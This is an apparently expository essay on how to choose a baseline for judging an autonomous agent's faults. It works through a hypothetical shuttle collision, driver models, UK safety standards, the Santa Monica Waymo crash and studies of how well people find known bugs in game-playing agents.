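Take the moment when the pedestrian has just stepped out from behind the van. The shuttle had kept its speed and it braked, so its chance of a collision was 0.50. A reviewer can subtract the baseline's chance from that figure to get the excess risk:

excess risk = R(what the agent did) − R(what the baseline would have done)

The best policy in the example slows beside the van, which gives a chance of 0.05. Suppose that human drivers slow for such a van 60% of the time and always brake when someone appears. Their chance is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.23. The shuttle's previous software also kept its speed and braked, so its chance is 0.50. Suppose also that the manufacturer simulates a driver who brakes after a fixed reaction time, starting when the pedestrian appears and at the shuttle's actual speed. The simulated driver reacts later than the shuttle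 did, and its chance is 0.60. Like the earlier figures, the 60% and the 0.60 are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of a collision once the pedestrian has appeared | Excess risk of the shuttle's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| Human who slows 60% of the time | 0.23 | +0.27 |
| Previous software | 0.50 | 0 |
| Driver model at the shuttle's actual speed | 0.60 | −0.10 |

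The pedestrian's lawyer would use the top row and the manufacturer's lawyer the bottom row, without disputing any of the numbers. The driver model takes over when the shuttle is already travelling fast, so a comparison with it tests only the late decision and can't show whether travelling fast was a mistake.

The human figure of 0.23 has a different problem because it averages drivers who slow and drivers who don't, so no single driver has that risk. The shuttle's risk was more than twice the average, yet four in ten of these drivers would also have kept their speed. Keeping speed was acceptable if all of these drivers count as careful. But if only those who slow count as careful, the right figure is 0.05, which makes the human baseline as strict as the best policy. A reviewer who chooses a human baseline therefore still has to say whether it describes what people do or what they ought to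 do.

### The best plan a computer can find

The best possible policy is an attractive baseline because a human standard might excuse too much in a machine that can look in every direction at once and never gets tired. Using it can also prevent unfair blame, since no improvement to the agent would have helped if even the best policy would have failed.

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) built AIProbe, a tool based on this idea, in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. They give the example of a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. The cause may be poor route planning, or a pallet that someone left across every possible route. They argue that people reflexively blame the agent in such cases, but retraining the robot will not help if the routes are blocked.

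AIProbe works in a simulator and does not need access to the agent's code or training. It generates thousands of tasks by dividing the range of each adjustable feature, such as the size of a room, into equal intervals and sampling from all of them. A separate planner then searches for a sequence of actions that completes each task safely. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model of the world. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If neither the planner nor a second, more systematic search finds a safe plan, AIProbe records an environment error.

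In one test, Mehta and colleagues used an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on lava, along with versions they had deliberately damaged, for instance by leaving out the lava's location. On average, about 6,815 of every 10,000 generated tasks were impossible. The undamaged agent completed all the feasible tasks, so a reviewer who simply counted failures would have blamed it for thousands of tasks that no agent could do. The damaged versions failed about 2,138 of the feasible tasks.

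In a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance system, however, the undamaged agent made about 263 errors, while the three damaged versions made between 96 and 125. A count of agent errors therefore doesn't reliably show which agent has the worse defect. AIProbe also doesn't identify which step in the agent's modelling or training caused an error. Mehta and colleagues leave that for later analysis.

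AIProbe compares only whether the agent and the planner completed the task. This suits sequential tasks, which often have several good paths, because the agent isn't penalized for taking a different one from the planner. But the planner, unlike a driver, can try an action in the simulator and, if it ends badly, go back a step and try another. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the planner can hit her in the simulation and then switch to a plan that avoids her. An agent that fails where such a planner succeeds may have failed only because it had no second attempt.

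The verdict also depends on where the investigator starts the task. If it starts before the shuttle reaches the van, the planner can find a plan that has the shuttle slow down, and most of the collisions will count as agent errors. If it starts when the pedestrian appears, the planner can only brake or swerve. Since swerving might have prevented as few as a fifth of the collisions, AIProbe could attribute up to 80% of them to the environment.

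### A careful and competent human

British law uses a human baseline for self-driving vehicles. The UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this benchmark to machines by requiring ministers to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, contains a draft that sets the minimum at that level.

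A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Untrained reviewers also find the standard fairly natural to use. In government-commissioned workshops, members of the public readily described this kind of driving in terms of behaviours such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions. But they also found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

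The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, had also proposed two other standards. One was to be safer overall than the average human driver, which is easier to measure but is little help in judging a particular decision. The other was to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause a "fault accident", which does not help a reviewer who is still trying to work out what counts as fault.

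Two of the draft's ten principles apply directly to the shuttle. They require vehicles to predict hazards and respond to them proactively, and to adapt their driving to the road. A reviewer who applied them would have to look at the approach to the van as well as the braking. But the principles do not give a speed for passing a parked van, so two experts could still disagree about whether the shuttle was going too fast.

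Some respondents instead wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government left this out, partly because Britain will have too few self-driving vehicles in the near future to show statistically whether they meet a target. Meeting a target also would not show whether a vehicle was at fault in a particular collision, since a fleet that hits far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do can still make a faulty decision on a particular street.

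The principles are mainly meant to help ministers decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The government expects that the same list of behaviours could also help assess collisions and decide on sanctions. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September 2026 and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same words, "competent and careful", and could come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

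### Replacing the human with equations

A regulator who wants a consistent standard can use a model in place of a human driver, as UN Regulation 157 does for automated lane-keeping systems. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the regulation uses two models of a careful and competent human driver, one of which responds after a reaction time. Testers run the model through simulated scenarios and record which ones end in a collision. The automated vehicle should do at least as well as the model.

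The arithmetic behind a simple model of this kind is short. A driver travelling at speed v, who reacts after time t and then brakes with constant deceleration a, needs a distance of

v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. If a pedestrian appears closer than that, the model hits them, and the tester files the collision with those that a careful driver could not have avoided. The weakness is that v is an input. The formula gives a stopping distance for whatever speed the tester enters, and nothing in it tests whether that speed was sensible beside a parked van.

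Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a more elaborate model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company uses it as a pass mark. NIEON's response time varies with what the paper calls ramp-up time, roughly how long a danger takes to become apparent, so the model responds faster to a sudden danger than to a gradual one. Waymo can make the test stricter by shifting the whole response-time curve, much like choosing a quicker percentile of the human population. The tests cover "responder-only" scenarios, in which the vehicle has to respond to a conflict that someone else started.

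Such models are useful in an inquiry because two reviewers who run the same model on the same recording will get the same answer, regardless of their sympathy for the pedestrian. Nobody has to remember or imagine what a driver would have done. However, the company under review may have built the model and chosen its settings, and an untrained reviewer can't easily check either. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader criticism that scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a way to assess driving as a whole.

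In June 2026 Waymo announced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD). The company says it can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, which would answer much of the criticism (Waymo, 2026). Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver keeps predicting what other vehicles might do. A measure of surprise accumulates as events depart from what the driver expects and prefers, and when the total passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. Its preferences include keeping enough distance to avoid positions where a collision is inevitable.

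Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three conflicts between vehicles: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that fails to give way at a junction. They adjusted the settings by hand to match human results in the first two, then used the same settings on the third, which is a fair test of whether the model generalises. None of the three involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, so the results don't show what ReD would do in the shuttle's situation.

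A good match with human behaviour shows only that the model drives like the people in the data, not that those people were careful and competent. The preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) discloses that four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo and that the company paid for part of the university's work. That doesn't make the model wrong, but a court might reasonably want someone independent of Waymo to run it.

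### Rules, specifications, old software and the agent's own predictions

Written rules are the easiest baseline for an outsider to apply. They are public, they exist before the accident, and anyone can compare a speed log with a speed limit. But they leave most decisions open. If the limit on the shuttle's street is 20 mph, the shuttle complies whether it passes the van at 18 mph or at 8 mph. Rules that do cover this choice tend to be general, such as a duty to drive according to the conditions, and a reviewer can apply them only by asking what a careful driver would have done.

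The developer's specification can be much more detailed. If it required the shuttle to slow beside any vehicle that blocks its view, keeping speed was a fault by the company's own standard, which the company would find hard to contest. But because the company writes the specification, it could allow full speed past parked vans, and the shuttle would not be at fault by that standard. A reviewer who judged only by the specification would therefore favor companies that set lower standards for their products.

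A company can run an agent and its previous software version on the same recorded situation, and any difference must come from the update. This comparison is useful in a dispute about whether an update made things worse, but it can't show that either version was good enough. That is why the shuttle matches its predecessor in the table but is still ten times as likely to hit the pedestrian as a shuttle that slowed.

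Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses with flashing red lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, later opened a query into whether the fix worked, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said that every affected car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The software could be both improved and still at fault, because software that passes fewer stopped buses than the old version is better but still breaks the law whenever it passes one.

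When the agent's own predictions are the standard, a decision is faulty if it was a poor choice given what the agent expected. This avoids hindsight because it uses only information the agent had. It can also expose a contradiction between a prediction and a decision. If the shuttle's software predicted that someone would probably step out but kept its speed anyway, the reviewer hardly needs an outside standard to find fault.

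Judging a decision by the agent's own predictions can make the test too easy to pass when those predictions are bad. Suppose the shuttle's software put the chance of a pedestrian at 1 in 100,000 instead of 2 in 1,000. By its own estimate, the risk of a collision at full speed was 0.000005 per pass, so keeping speed was a reasonable choice. The fault is then in the prediction, and the reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent, such as records from similar streets, to find it.

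### Before the pedestrian appeared

Every figure in the table assumes that the pedestrian has stepped out, but nobody had when the shuttle chose its speed. At that point, the risk per pass was only 0.001 at full speed and 0.0001 if the shuttle slowed. Slowing divides the risk by ten in both cases, but the difference in risk between the two speeds is 0.45 once the pedestrian has appeared and only 0.0009 beforehand. The same decision can sound reckless or ordinary depending on which difference a lawyer presents to the jury. Jurors also know that the shuttle hit someone, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. A related mistake, outcome bias, is to judge the decision by how it turned out.

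It is fairer to judge the early decision by foresight, because the shuttle could not have acted on what it couldn't know. But that doesn't make the decision acceptable, because a risk that nobody would notice in a single driver can be serious in a policy that a large fleet follows. One human driver might pass such a van once a day, while the fleet could do so 10,000 times a day. It would have about ten collisions a day at full speed and one if it slowed.

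Foresight also brings in the cost of caution. Slowing is worthwhile if

c < (0.001 − 0.0001) × H

where c is the cost of slowing once and H is the harm of a collision, measured in the same units. Slowing prevents one collision in about 1,111 passes. If it costs five seconds each time, the price of preventing a collision is about 93 minutes of delay, which most people would accept. If pedestrians stepped out a hundred times less often, the price would be about 154 hours, and some would start to object, especially if the harm was usually a bruise.

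There is no agreed value of c or H for a street. In the British consultation, some respondents thought that "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines. Others feared that a higher standard would delay the introduction of vehicles that could save lives, and one warned that very cautious vehicles might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively. Using the best possible policy as the standard doesn't avoid this disagreement, since a computer can't find that policy until someone has told it how much a minute is worth.

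Hidden information makes the choice of standard even harder. A policy that could see through the van would slow on only two passes in every thousand and hit almost nobody, so it would outperform any policy that has to guess, while losing almost no time. A reviewer who uses it as the baseline will fault the shuttle for missing things its sensors could not detect. It is more reasonable to compare the shuttle with the best policy that has the same view of the street. However, a manufacturer could then reduce its duty by fitting worse sensors, so a reviewer may need a separate standard for the sensors.

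A good baseline driver might also never have got into the situation under review. If a careful driver would not have been at full speed with a pedestrian five metres ahead, there may be no answer to what that driver would have done next. The reviewer can imagine the driver taking over at the last moment, but that excuses the shuttle's earlier driving. The reviewer can instead imagine the driver taking over earlier, but there is no agreed limit on how far back to go, because the driver might have slowed at the van, chosen a quieter street or declined to drive at that hour.

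How a reviewer judges an early decision also depends on what they assume would happen afterwards. Once the pedestrian has appeared, a shuttle that kept its speed could reduce its chance of a collision to 0.40 by swerving. Keeping speed added 0.35 to the risk if the reviewer assumes this best late move would follow, and 0.45 if they assume the braking that actually followed. If an emergency system could cut the chance of a collision to 0.01, hardly anyone would call keeping speed a fault. Engineers can make an early error harmless by improving what happens later, and a reviewer who compares only final results will then miss the error.

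### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The case shares many features with the shuttle example, and people almost immediately began arguing about what baseline to judge the car against.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, partly from video. At about 8:30 a.m., five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the southbound lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly behind the large Chevrolet ahead. The Waymo car, which had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left, was travelling north at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

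Waymo defended itself in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post from the following days. The post says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

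The claim may well be right for its baseline, which corresponds to the bottom row of the shuttle table, where the model takes over at the vehicle's actual speed and reacts more slowly. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to that starting point. He thinks the post relies on a model like NIEON, which does not test whether the car should have been more cautious before the child became visible. He considers a child coming out between cars an ordinary event at school drop-off time, and thinks a careful driver would have adjusted to it. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken a different route.

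Koopman wrote before the NTSB published its preliminary facts, some of which complicate his argument. He contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit until it sees a collision coming. The car was traveling at 17 mph, and the limit where the girl was hit was 25 mph. But the impact was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, and the car had just turned at a stop sign. The preliminary facts don't show whether the software had chosen 17 mph because of the queue and the school or was still accelerating to 25.

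By a rough estimate from Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going less than about 15.9 mph when it began to brake, at the same point and equally hard. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Braking from 17 mph to at most 6 mph reduced that square by at least 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is about 15.9.

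The modelled human took off only 17² − 14² = 93 because they started braking later. The remaining 160 represents the distance that their slower reaction used up, and that distance shrinks as the approach speed v falls. If the human brakes as hard as the car did, they stop in time when

v² + 160 × (v / 17) ≤ 253

which gives a speed of about 12 mph. So an attentive human with ordinary reactions could probably have avoided contact by approaching at 12 mph instead of 17. The estimate ignores the time that brakes take to build up force, and the published speeds are approximate. A slower car would also have reached the spot later, when the girl might have been clear of it, since she had already crossed most of the car's path. Still, it turns the dispute into something an untrained reviewer can judge: would a careful driver have passed that queue, at that time of day, at 12 mph or less?

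The official inquiries could draw on several baselines at once. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation on 28 January, covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, a standard close to that of a careful human driver. It also covers the system's intended behaviour around schools, a matter of specification, and its adherence to posted speed limits, a matter of written rules. The car could pass one of these tests and fail another. The document describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB later found vehicles queuing at a stop sign. This difference affects the human baseline because what a careful driver should expect depends on what the other cars are doing.

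NHTSA also asked Waymo for synchronised displays of the car's planned paths and the movements it predicted for other road users. These could show whether the car was going 17 mph as a precaution. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she came out from between the cars.

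No inquiry has published a conclusion. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause, and Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to its investigation. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also met with the company and reviewed the collision. The Reuters report on the school buses mentions NHTSA's investigation of the January collision but gives no outcome.

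### Fault labels in 563 crash reports

*CrashML Analyzer* (Rwejuna, Majid and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the engineering body SAE International, proposes using software to determine who was at fault in a collision. It draws on 563 reports of collisions involving automated vehicles, filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles between 2019 and 2024. The automated vehicle was not at fault in 69.4% of cases and fully at fault in 22.6%. The remaining 8.0% presumably covers shared or unclear fault.

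Rwejuna and colleagues then trained three machine-learning models to reproduce the fault labels, which they did with an average accuracy of 96%. Answering "not at fault" every time would have scored 69.4%, so the models had clearly learned a pattern. The researchers suggest that the method could give an early indication of fault and might replace tedious manual review.

The percentages have no clear meaning without the standard used to label fault, and the paper's abstract does not define one. Its list of key factors, which includes where the damage was, how the vehicles were moving and the conditions at the time, offers a hint. The location of the damage would matter a great deal to someone who assigned fault by traffic convention, for instance by blaming the driver behind in a rear-end collision. By that convention, an automated car that brakes hard for a plastic bag is not at fault when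 another car hits it from behind, although a careful human might never have braked. Labels based on this convention could also fail to identify fault in a car that was within the speed limit but too fast for the street.

An accuracy of 96% means that the models usually agree with the labels, whatever standard the labels follow. If the people who assigned fault relied on accounts written by the vehicles' operators, the models may have learned to reproduce the operators' views of their own collisions. An insurer who wants to rely on the 22.6% figure should first ask for the instructions the labelers followed.

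## Testing reviewers on faults that are known to exist

Measuring how accurate reviewers are requires cases in which the faults are already known. Real accidents rarely provide them, because there is usually no better account against which to check the inquiry's findings. Researchers therefore test reviewers on a system whose known faults are recorded in a reference fault list, and count how many of those faults each reviewer finds.

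Studies that test reviewers on known faults usually report recall and precision. Recall is the share of the listed faults that a reviewer found, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that match a listed fault. A reviewer who calls every decision faulty gets perfect recall but poor precision, while one who makes only a single, correct report gets perfect precision but poor recall. Both figures matter in an inquiry because a missed fault can cause another accident, and a false report can cost a company money for a defect its product doesn't have.

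### Where the known faults come from

For a learned agent, what belongs on the list of known faults depends on what the user wants from it. A cautious player and a reckless one might need different lists for the same game. A researcher can make one list for everybody by looking for faults that nobody would defend, or by deliberately damaging an agent.

Khanna and colleagues wanted faults that nobody would dispute, so they wrote scripts that searched the agent's predictions for events that the rules of their strategy game make impossible, then checked the results by hand. In one case, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two "immortals", the most expensive kind of troop, in the next round. The opponent had only one building that produces them, and a building produces one troop per round.

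Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value*, turned such rules into database searches and ran them on one lost game by an agent of the same design. Among 103,520 predicted changes from one state of the board to the next, they found 26,540 in which an enemy base gained health, which can't happen. One badly learned fact about health could have produced all 26,540, so the number of faults, and therefore recall, depends partly on whether the researcher counts each wrong prediction or only the defect behind them.

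The rules can be wrong too. Lam and colleagues asked seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning to write rules for the same game. Of their 126 rules, 98 were sound, 12 described things that are usually but not always true, and 16 were based on a misunderstanding of the game. If a researcher had used all 126 unchecked, about one in eight would have put false entries on the list.

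The main weakness of harvesting is that it misses faults of strategy. An agent that spends too much on income in round 3 plays badly, but it breaks no rule and its predictions may all be possible, so a search for broken rules won't find the fault. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent would want to know about it.

In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) deliberately made weaker game-playing agents by copying a trained neural network and adding random noise to the numerical settings in one of its layers. These "mutant agents" play worse than the original, and more noise usually makes them worse still. The researchers also list other ways to vary an agent's quality, such as saving copies at different stages of training, training it too narrowly against particular opponents, or corrupting what it perceives or does. Mutants do have faults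 of strategy, but the researcher knows only that the agent as a whole has become worse, not which of its moves are bad, so there is no list of bad decisions for a reviewer to find.

A third approach starts from mistakes programmers really make. *µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) draws on 2,787 posts and code records about reinforcement learning from GitHub and Stack Exchange, where programmers share code and ask for help. Two researchers labelled each item. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.546 at first and 0.926 after discussing their differences. The researchers sorted the faults into 48 types, derived 15 ways of planting such faults in a new agent, and built eight of these into a tool.

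For example, the tool can change the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. An agent trained with a very low discount factor will take a small gain now over a larger one later. That is a fault of strategy with a known cause, which neither harvesting nor random noise provides. But the known fault is in the training setup, so to test a reviewer who sees only the agent's behaviour, someone would still have to work out which of its decisions the setting made worse.

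Thomas and colleagues also discard planted faults that make poor tests. They train several pairs of agents, one normal and one altered, with the same random starting conditions within each pair, and compare how often the two succeed. If the altered agent fails in more than 90% of the training situations that the normal one handles, they consider the fault too obvious. If there is no reliable difference even in those situations, they treat the fault as having no effect. This suits their purpose of grading programs that generate test situations, but it would remove some faults that a human reviewer ought to catch. For example, a shuttle that slows for the right van because it misreads an advertisement would behave like a sound one until the advertisement changed.

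| Source of the faults | What the researcher knows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Which prediction or decision is wrong | Bad strategy that breaks no rule |
| Random noise in a working agent | Which agent performs worse, and by how much | Which decisions are bad, and why |
| Planted programming mistakes | What went wrong in training | Which decisions it spoiled |

Listing strategic faults decision by decision would require a standard of good play, and the choice of standard would affect every reviewer's score.

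### Sixty-five players and ten bugs

Khanna and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind with reviewers who had no AI training. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and excluded anyone who had taken a class in AI or machine learning. Participants watched a replay of a game the agent lost and had to find "problems" in its play. The researchers paused the replay at two decisions, in rounds 8 and 15, and let participants spend 10 to 40 minutes on each.

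At each pause, participants saw a search tree, a diagram of the futures the agent had considered. It covered five of the agent's 20 candidate purchases, with the opponent's expected replies, the predicted states of the board and the estimated chances of winning. The trees contained ten bugs, five at each pause. Half were impossible predictions about the board and half were mistaken estimates of who would win.

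All ten bugs started as natural errors, but people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the subtler ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of them by editing values in the tree. In one, the agent appeared to expect 21 marines in a lane where its four buildings could have supplied at most four. The only bug they left unedited was a predicted future that had one fewer marine than two otherwise identical futures.

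A coin toss decided which participants would also follow After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). It adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised to assess people's decisions after an exercise. A facilitator runs the session and one or more assessors do the judging:

1. The facilitator defines the domain, which here means the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
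3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what there is to learn from this decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor writes down what there is to learn from all of them together.

The experiment tested the effect of only part of this procedure, because both groups got the tutorial, which covered the first two steps, and predicted the agent's next move before watching it. The 33 participants in the AAR/AI group then had to say what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They answered similar questions about every problem they reported and could give each problem a label. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 participants described what the agent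 had done and then searched the same tree in any order.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten bugs | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, impossible predictions | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, mistaken estimates of who would win | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The procedure helped a lot, even though the explanation was the same. Recall almost tripled, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.0001). The gain in precision is less certain because it only just passes the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues also describe AAR/AI participants as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities, and it makes the effect sound larger than the gain in recall does.

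An organisation that has bought an explanation tool may therefore get more from it by giving its reviewers a procedure. It is less clear which part of the procedure to copy, because the AAR/AI group received the questions, the row-by-row search and the labels together. That group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the benefit may have come from looking for longer. Participants' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the groups, though about a fifth of participants did not fill in that questionnaire.

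Participants tended to score higher if they used labels about predictions, such as "overestimation of ability", about arithmetic, such as "battlefield counting issues", or about the game itself. Several of them seem to have checked the tree by counting troops from one state to the next and reporting any total that didn't add up. This takes patience and knowledge of the game, but no knowledge of machine learning. Labels like "problem2" were not associated with higher scores. The labels may not show why some participants did better, because better reviewers may simply have written better labels.

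Even with the procedure, reviewers missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and without it they missed more than nine tenths. The bugs were impossible events in a game the reviewers knew, and most were exaggerated. The researchers had also selected that part of the tree because it contained bugs. Nobody in the group without AAR/AI found the one bug that wasn't exaggerated. Khanna and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the two-hour sessions, and more time might well have helped. But a real investigator would have to search far more than two decisions, without knowing whether any of them contained a fault.

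### Reports that matched nothing on the list

A precision of 0.179 looks as if more than 80% of the reports were false alarms. The scoring doesn't support that reading.

Participants could earn up to two points for each bug, one for marking its location and one for describing it. With ten bugs,

recall = points earned / 20

precision = points earned / (2 × number of reports)

A participant's best marks for each bug counted only once, so reporting the same bug again lowered precision without adding points. In an example Khanna and colleagues invented to explain the method, a participant files four reports, each marking the location of a real bug, and gets a precision of only 38%. About 70 times, participants marked a place and then cleared it with a label such as "no problem". The formula divides by all the reports a participant submitted, so these appear to count as misses.

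Even so, most reports added nothing new. On average, the AAR/AI group found the equivalent of 2.3 complete bugs in about 13 reports, and the other group found 0.8 in about six. The seven extra reports yielded about 1.5 extra bugs, or roughly one for every four and a half reports. That is a better rate than the group without AAR/AI achieved, so the procedure did more than increase the number of reports.

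Some of the reports that matched nothing on the list may still have been right. The list may have been incomplete. The agent that Lam and colleagues searched broke a single rule in about a quarter of its predictions, so a tree from a similar agent could easily contain real errors beyond the ten listed. Participants could also report bad strategy, since the researchers had told them, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem". A participant who objected to a poor purchase could be right under the paper's own definition of a failure and still score zero.

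Other reports are hard to judge. One participant noticed that the agent planned to add a troop while it expected the opponent to save money, yet its estimated chance of winning stayed at 98%. The participant thought it should rise. The estimate might be faulty, or another troop might hardly matter when the game is nearly won. The paper gives no separate count of reports that were reasonable but off the list. The researchers could have obtained one by asking expert players to judge every report without knowing which group it came from.

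### What participants knew before they started

The researchers told all the participants in advance that the agent would lose. This was realistic, since accident investigators also know how things turned out, but the experiment doesn't show how knowing the outcome affected people's judgements. It could have made them search harder and find more bugs, or made ordinary moves look like blunders, which is the same outcome bias that affects judgements of the shuttle's speed. Both groups were told the agent would lose, so this can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it may have changed the absolute figures. The researchers could have tested this by telling half of the participants that the agent would win.

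Every participant reviewed decisions that contained bugs, and there was no bug-free replay for comparison, so nobody can calculate how often these reviewers would have accused a sound agent. A manufacturer would want to know this rate before accepting such a reviewer's findings. Precision can't replace it, because precision depends on how many faults there were to find.

The score also doesn't measure whether reviewers could trace the loss to a decision. The tree included purchases that the agent ranked near the bottom, and a wrong prediction about one of those may have had no effect, so a participant could find all ten bugs and still not know why the agent lost.

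### Telling a better agent from a worse one

Many people need to compare AI systems rather than find individual faults. Someone choosing between two self-driving cars, for example, mainly wants to know which drives better. Dodge and colleagues used mutant agents to test this kind of judgement. Their agents played a four-in-a-row version of noughts and crosses on a nine-by-four board. The original agent and five mutants played 1,000 games in every pairing, and the number of wins gave the true ranking. Ten people aged 20 to 68 then tried to rank the six agents. Two came from computer science, and the others came from fields including art, finance and engineering.

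Participants chose which agents to watch and could look at charts of how an agent scored each available square. The researchers adapted AAR/AI to whole games, so after each game participants wrote what had happened, what they had noticed, whether the chart had helped and what the agent should change.

The ten people did fairly well, and two got the whole order right. On average, each person put 2.9 of the six agents in the right place, compared with one expected from random ranking. Of the 31 misplacements, 23 were off by only one rank. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst, but each of the two middle agents was placed correctly by only three. Those two were almost equal when they met, with 526 wins to 474, so confusing them hardly seems a serious mistake.

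The study had no group that watched the games without the charts. Participants could see who won, so they may have ranked the agents largely by results. Because the study had only ten participants, Dodge and colleagues treated it as qualitative.

Even this ranking depends on what the agent is for. The fourth-ranked agent won more games in the tournament than the fifth, 2,017 to 1,474. But against an opponent that chose squares at random, the fifth won 81.4% of its games and the fourth won 73.0%. A buyer who expected weak opponents would have good reason to prefer the fifth.

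### Experts with the same kind of tree

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes five people who, unlike the game players, understood the technology. They used search trees to look for flaws in an agent playing the same strategy game. Three were among the main developers of the system, and the other two had designed the agent and its training. They worked together for about four hours on games the agent had lost.

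They found several kinds of flaw. The agent expected a base to regain health, predicted troops that no building could have produced, and kept planning beyond a future in which it had already lost. They then wrote a script to look for rising base health in six lost games, and in four of them found it at the last decision before the defeat. Technical skill helped them turn one observation into a search of every decision, though an untrained player could supply the rule and ask a programmer to write the script.

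The experts' accuracy can't be compared with the players', because there was no reference list of flaws against which to score the experts' recall. They may have missed as large a share of the flaws as the players did. They also had more time, worked as a team and chose which decisions to inspect. Their work does give reason for caution about the list of ten bugs in the later experiment, since several are of kinds that the experts had found in a tree. A fault that such a tree can't show, such as a good purchase that the agent never considered, was unlikely to get onto either list.

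The experts soon gave up on early decisions, where the agent gave nearly every option the same chance of winning, and concentrated on moments just before that chance suddenly dropped. This saves time, but it biases the search toward faults that show up in the agent's own estimates. A reviewer of the shuttle who searched this way would focus on the moment when the pedestrian appeared rather than the earlier choice of speed, because a system that didn't predict the danger would have shown no drop until then.

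### Benchmarks that leave the work to software

Two papers from 2026 offer standard sets of known faults for reinforcement-learning agents, but neither tests human reviewers. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) provides thousands of recorded runs from seven simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and playing Pong. In these runs, a planted fault sometimes replaces the action the policy chose with a different one, as if the shuttle's software ordered full braking and the vehicle steered left instead.

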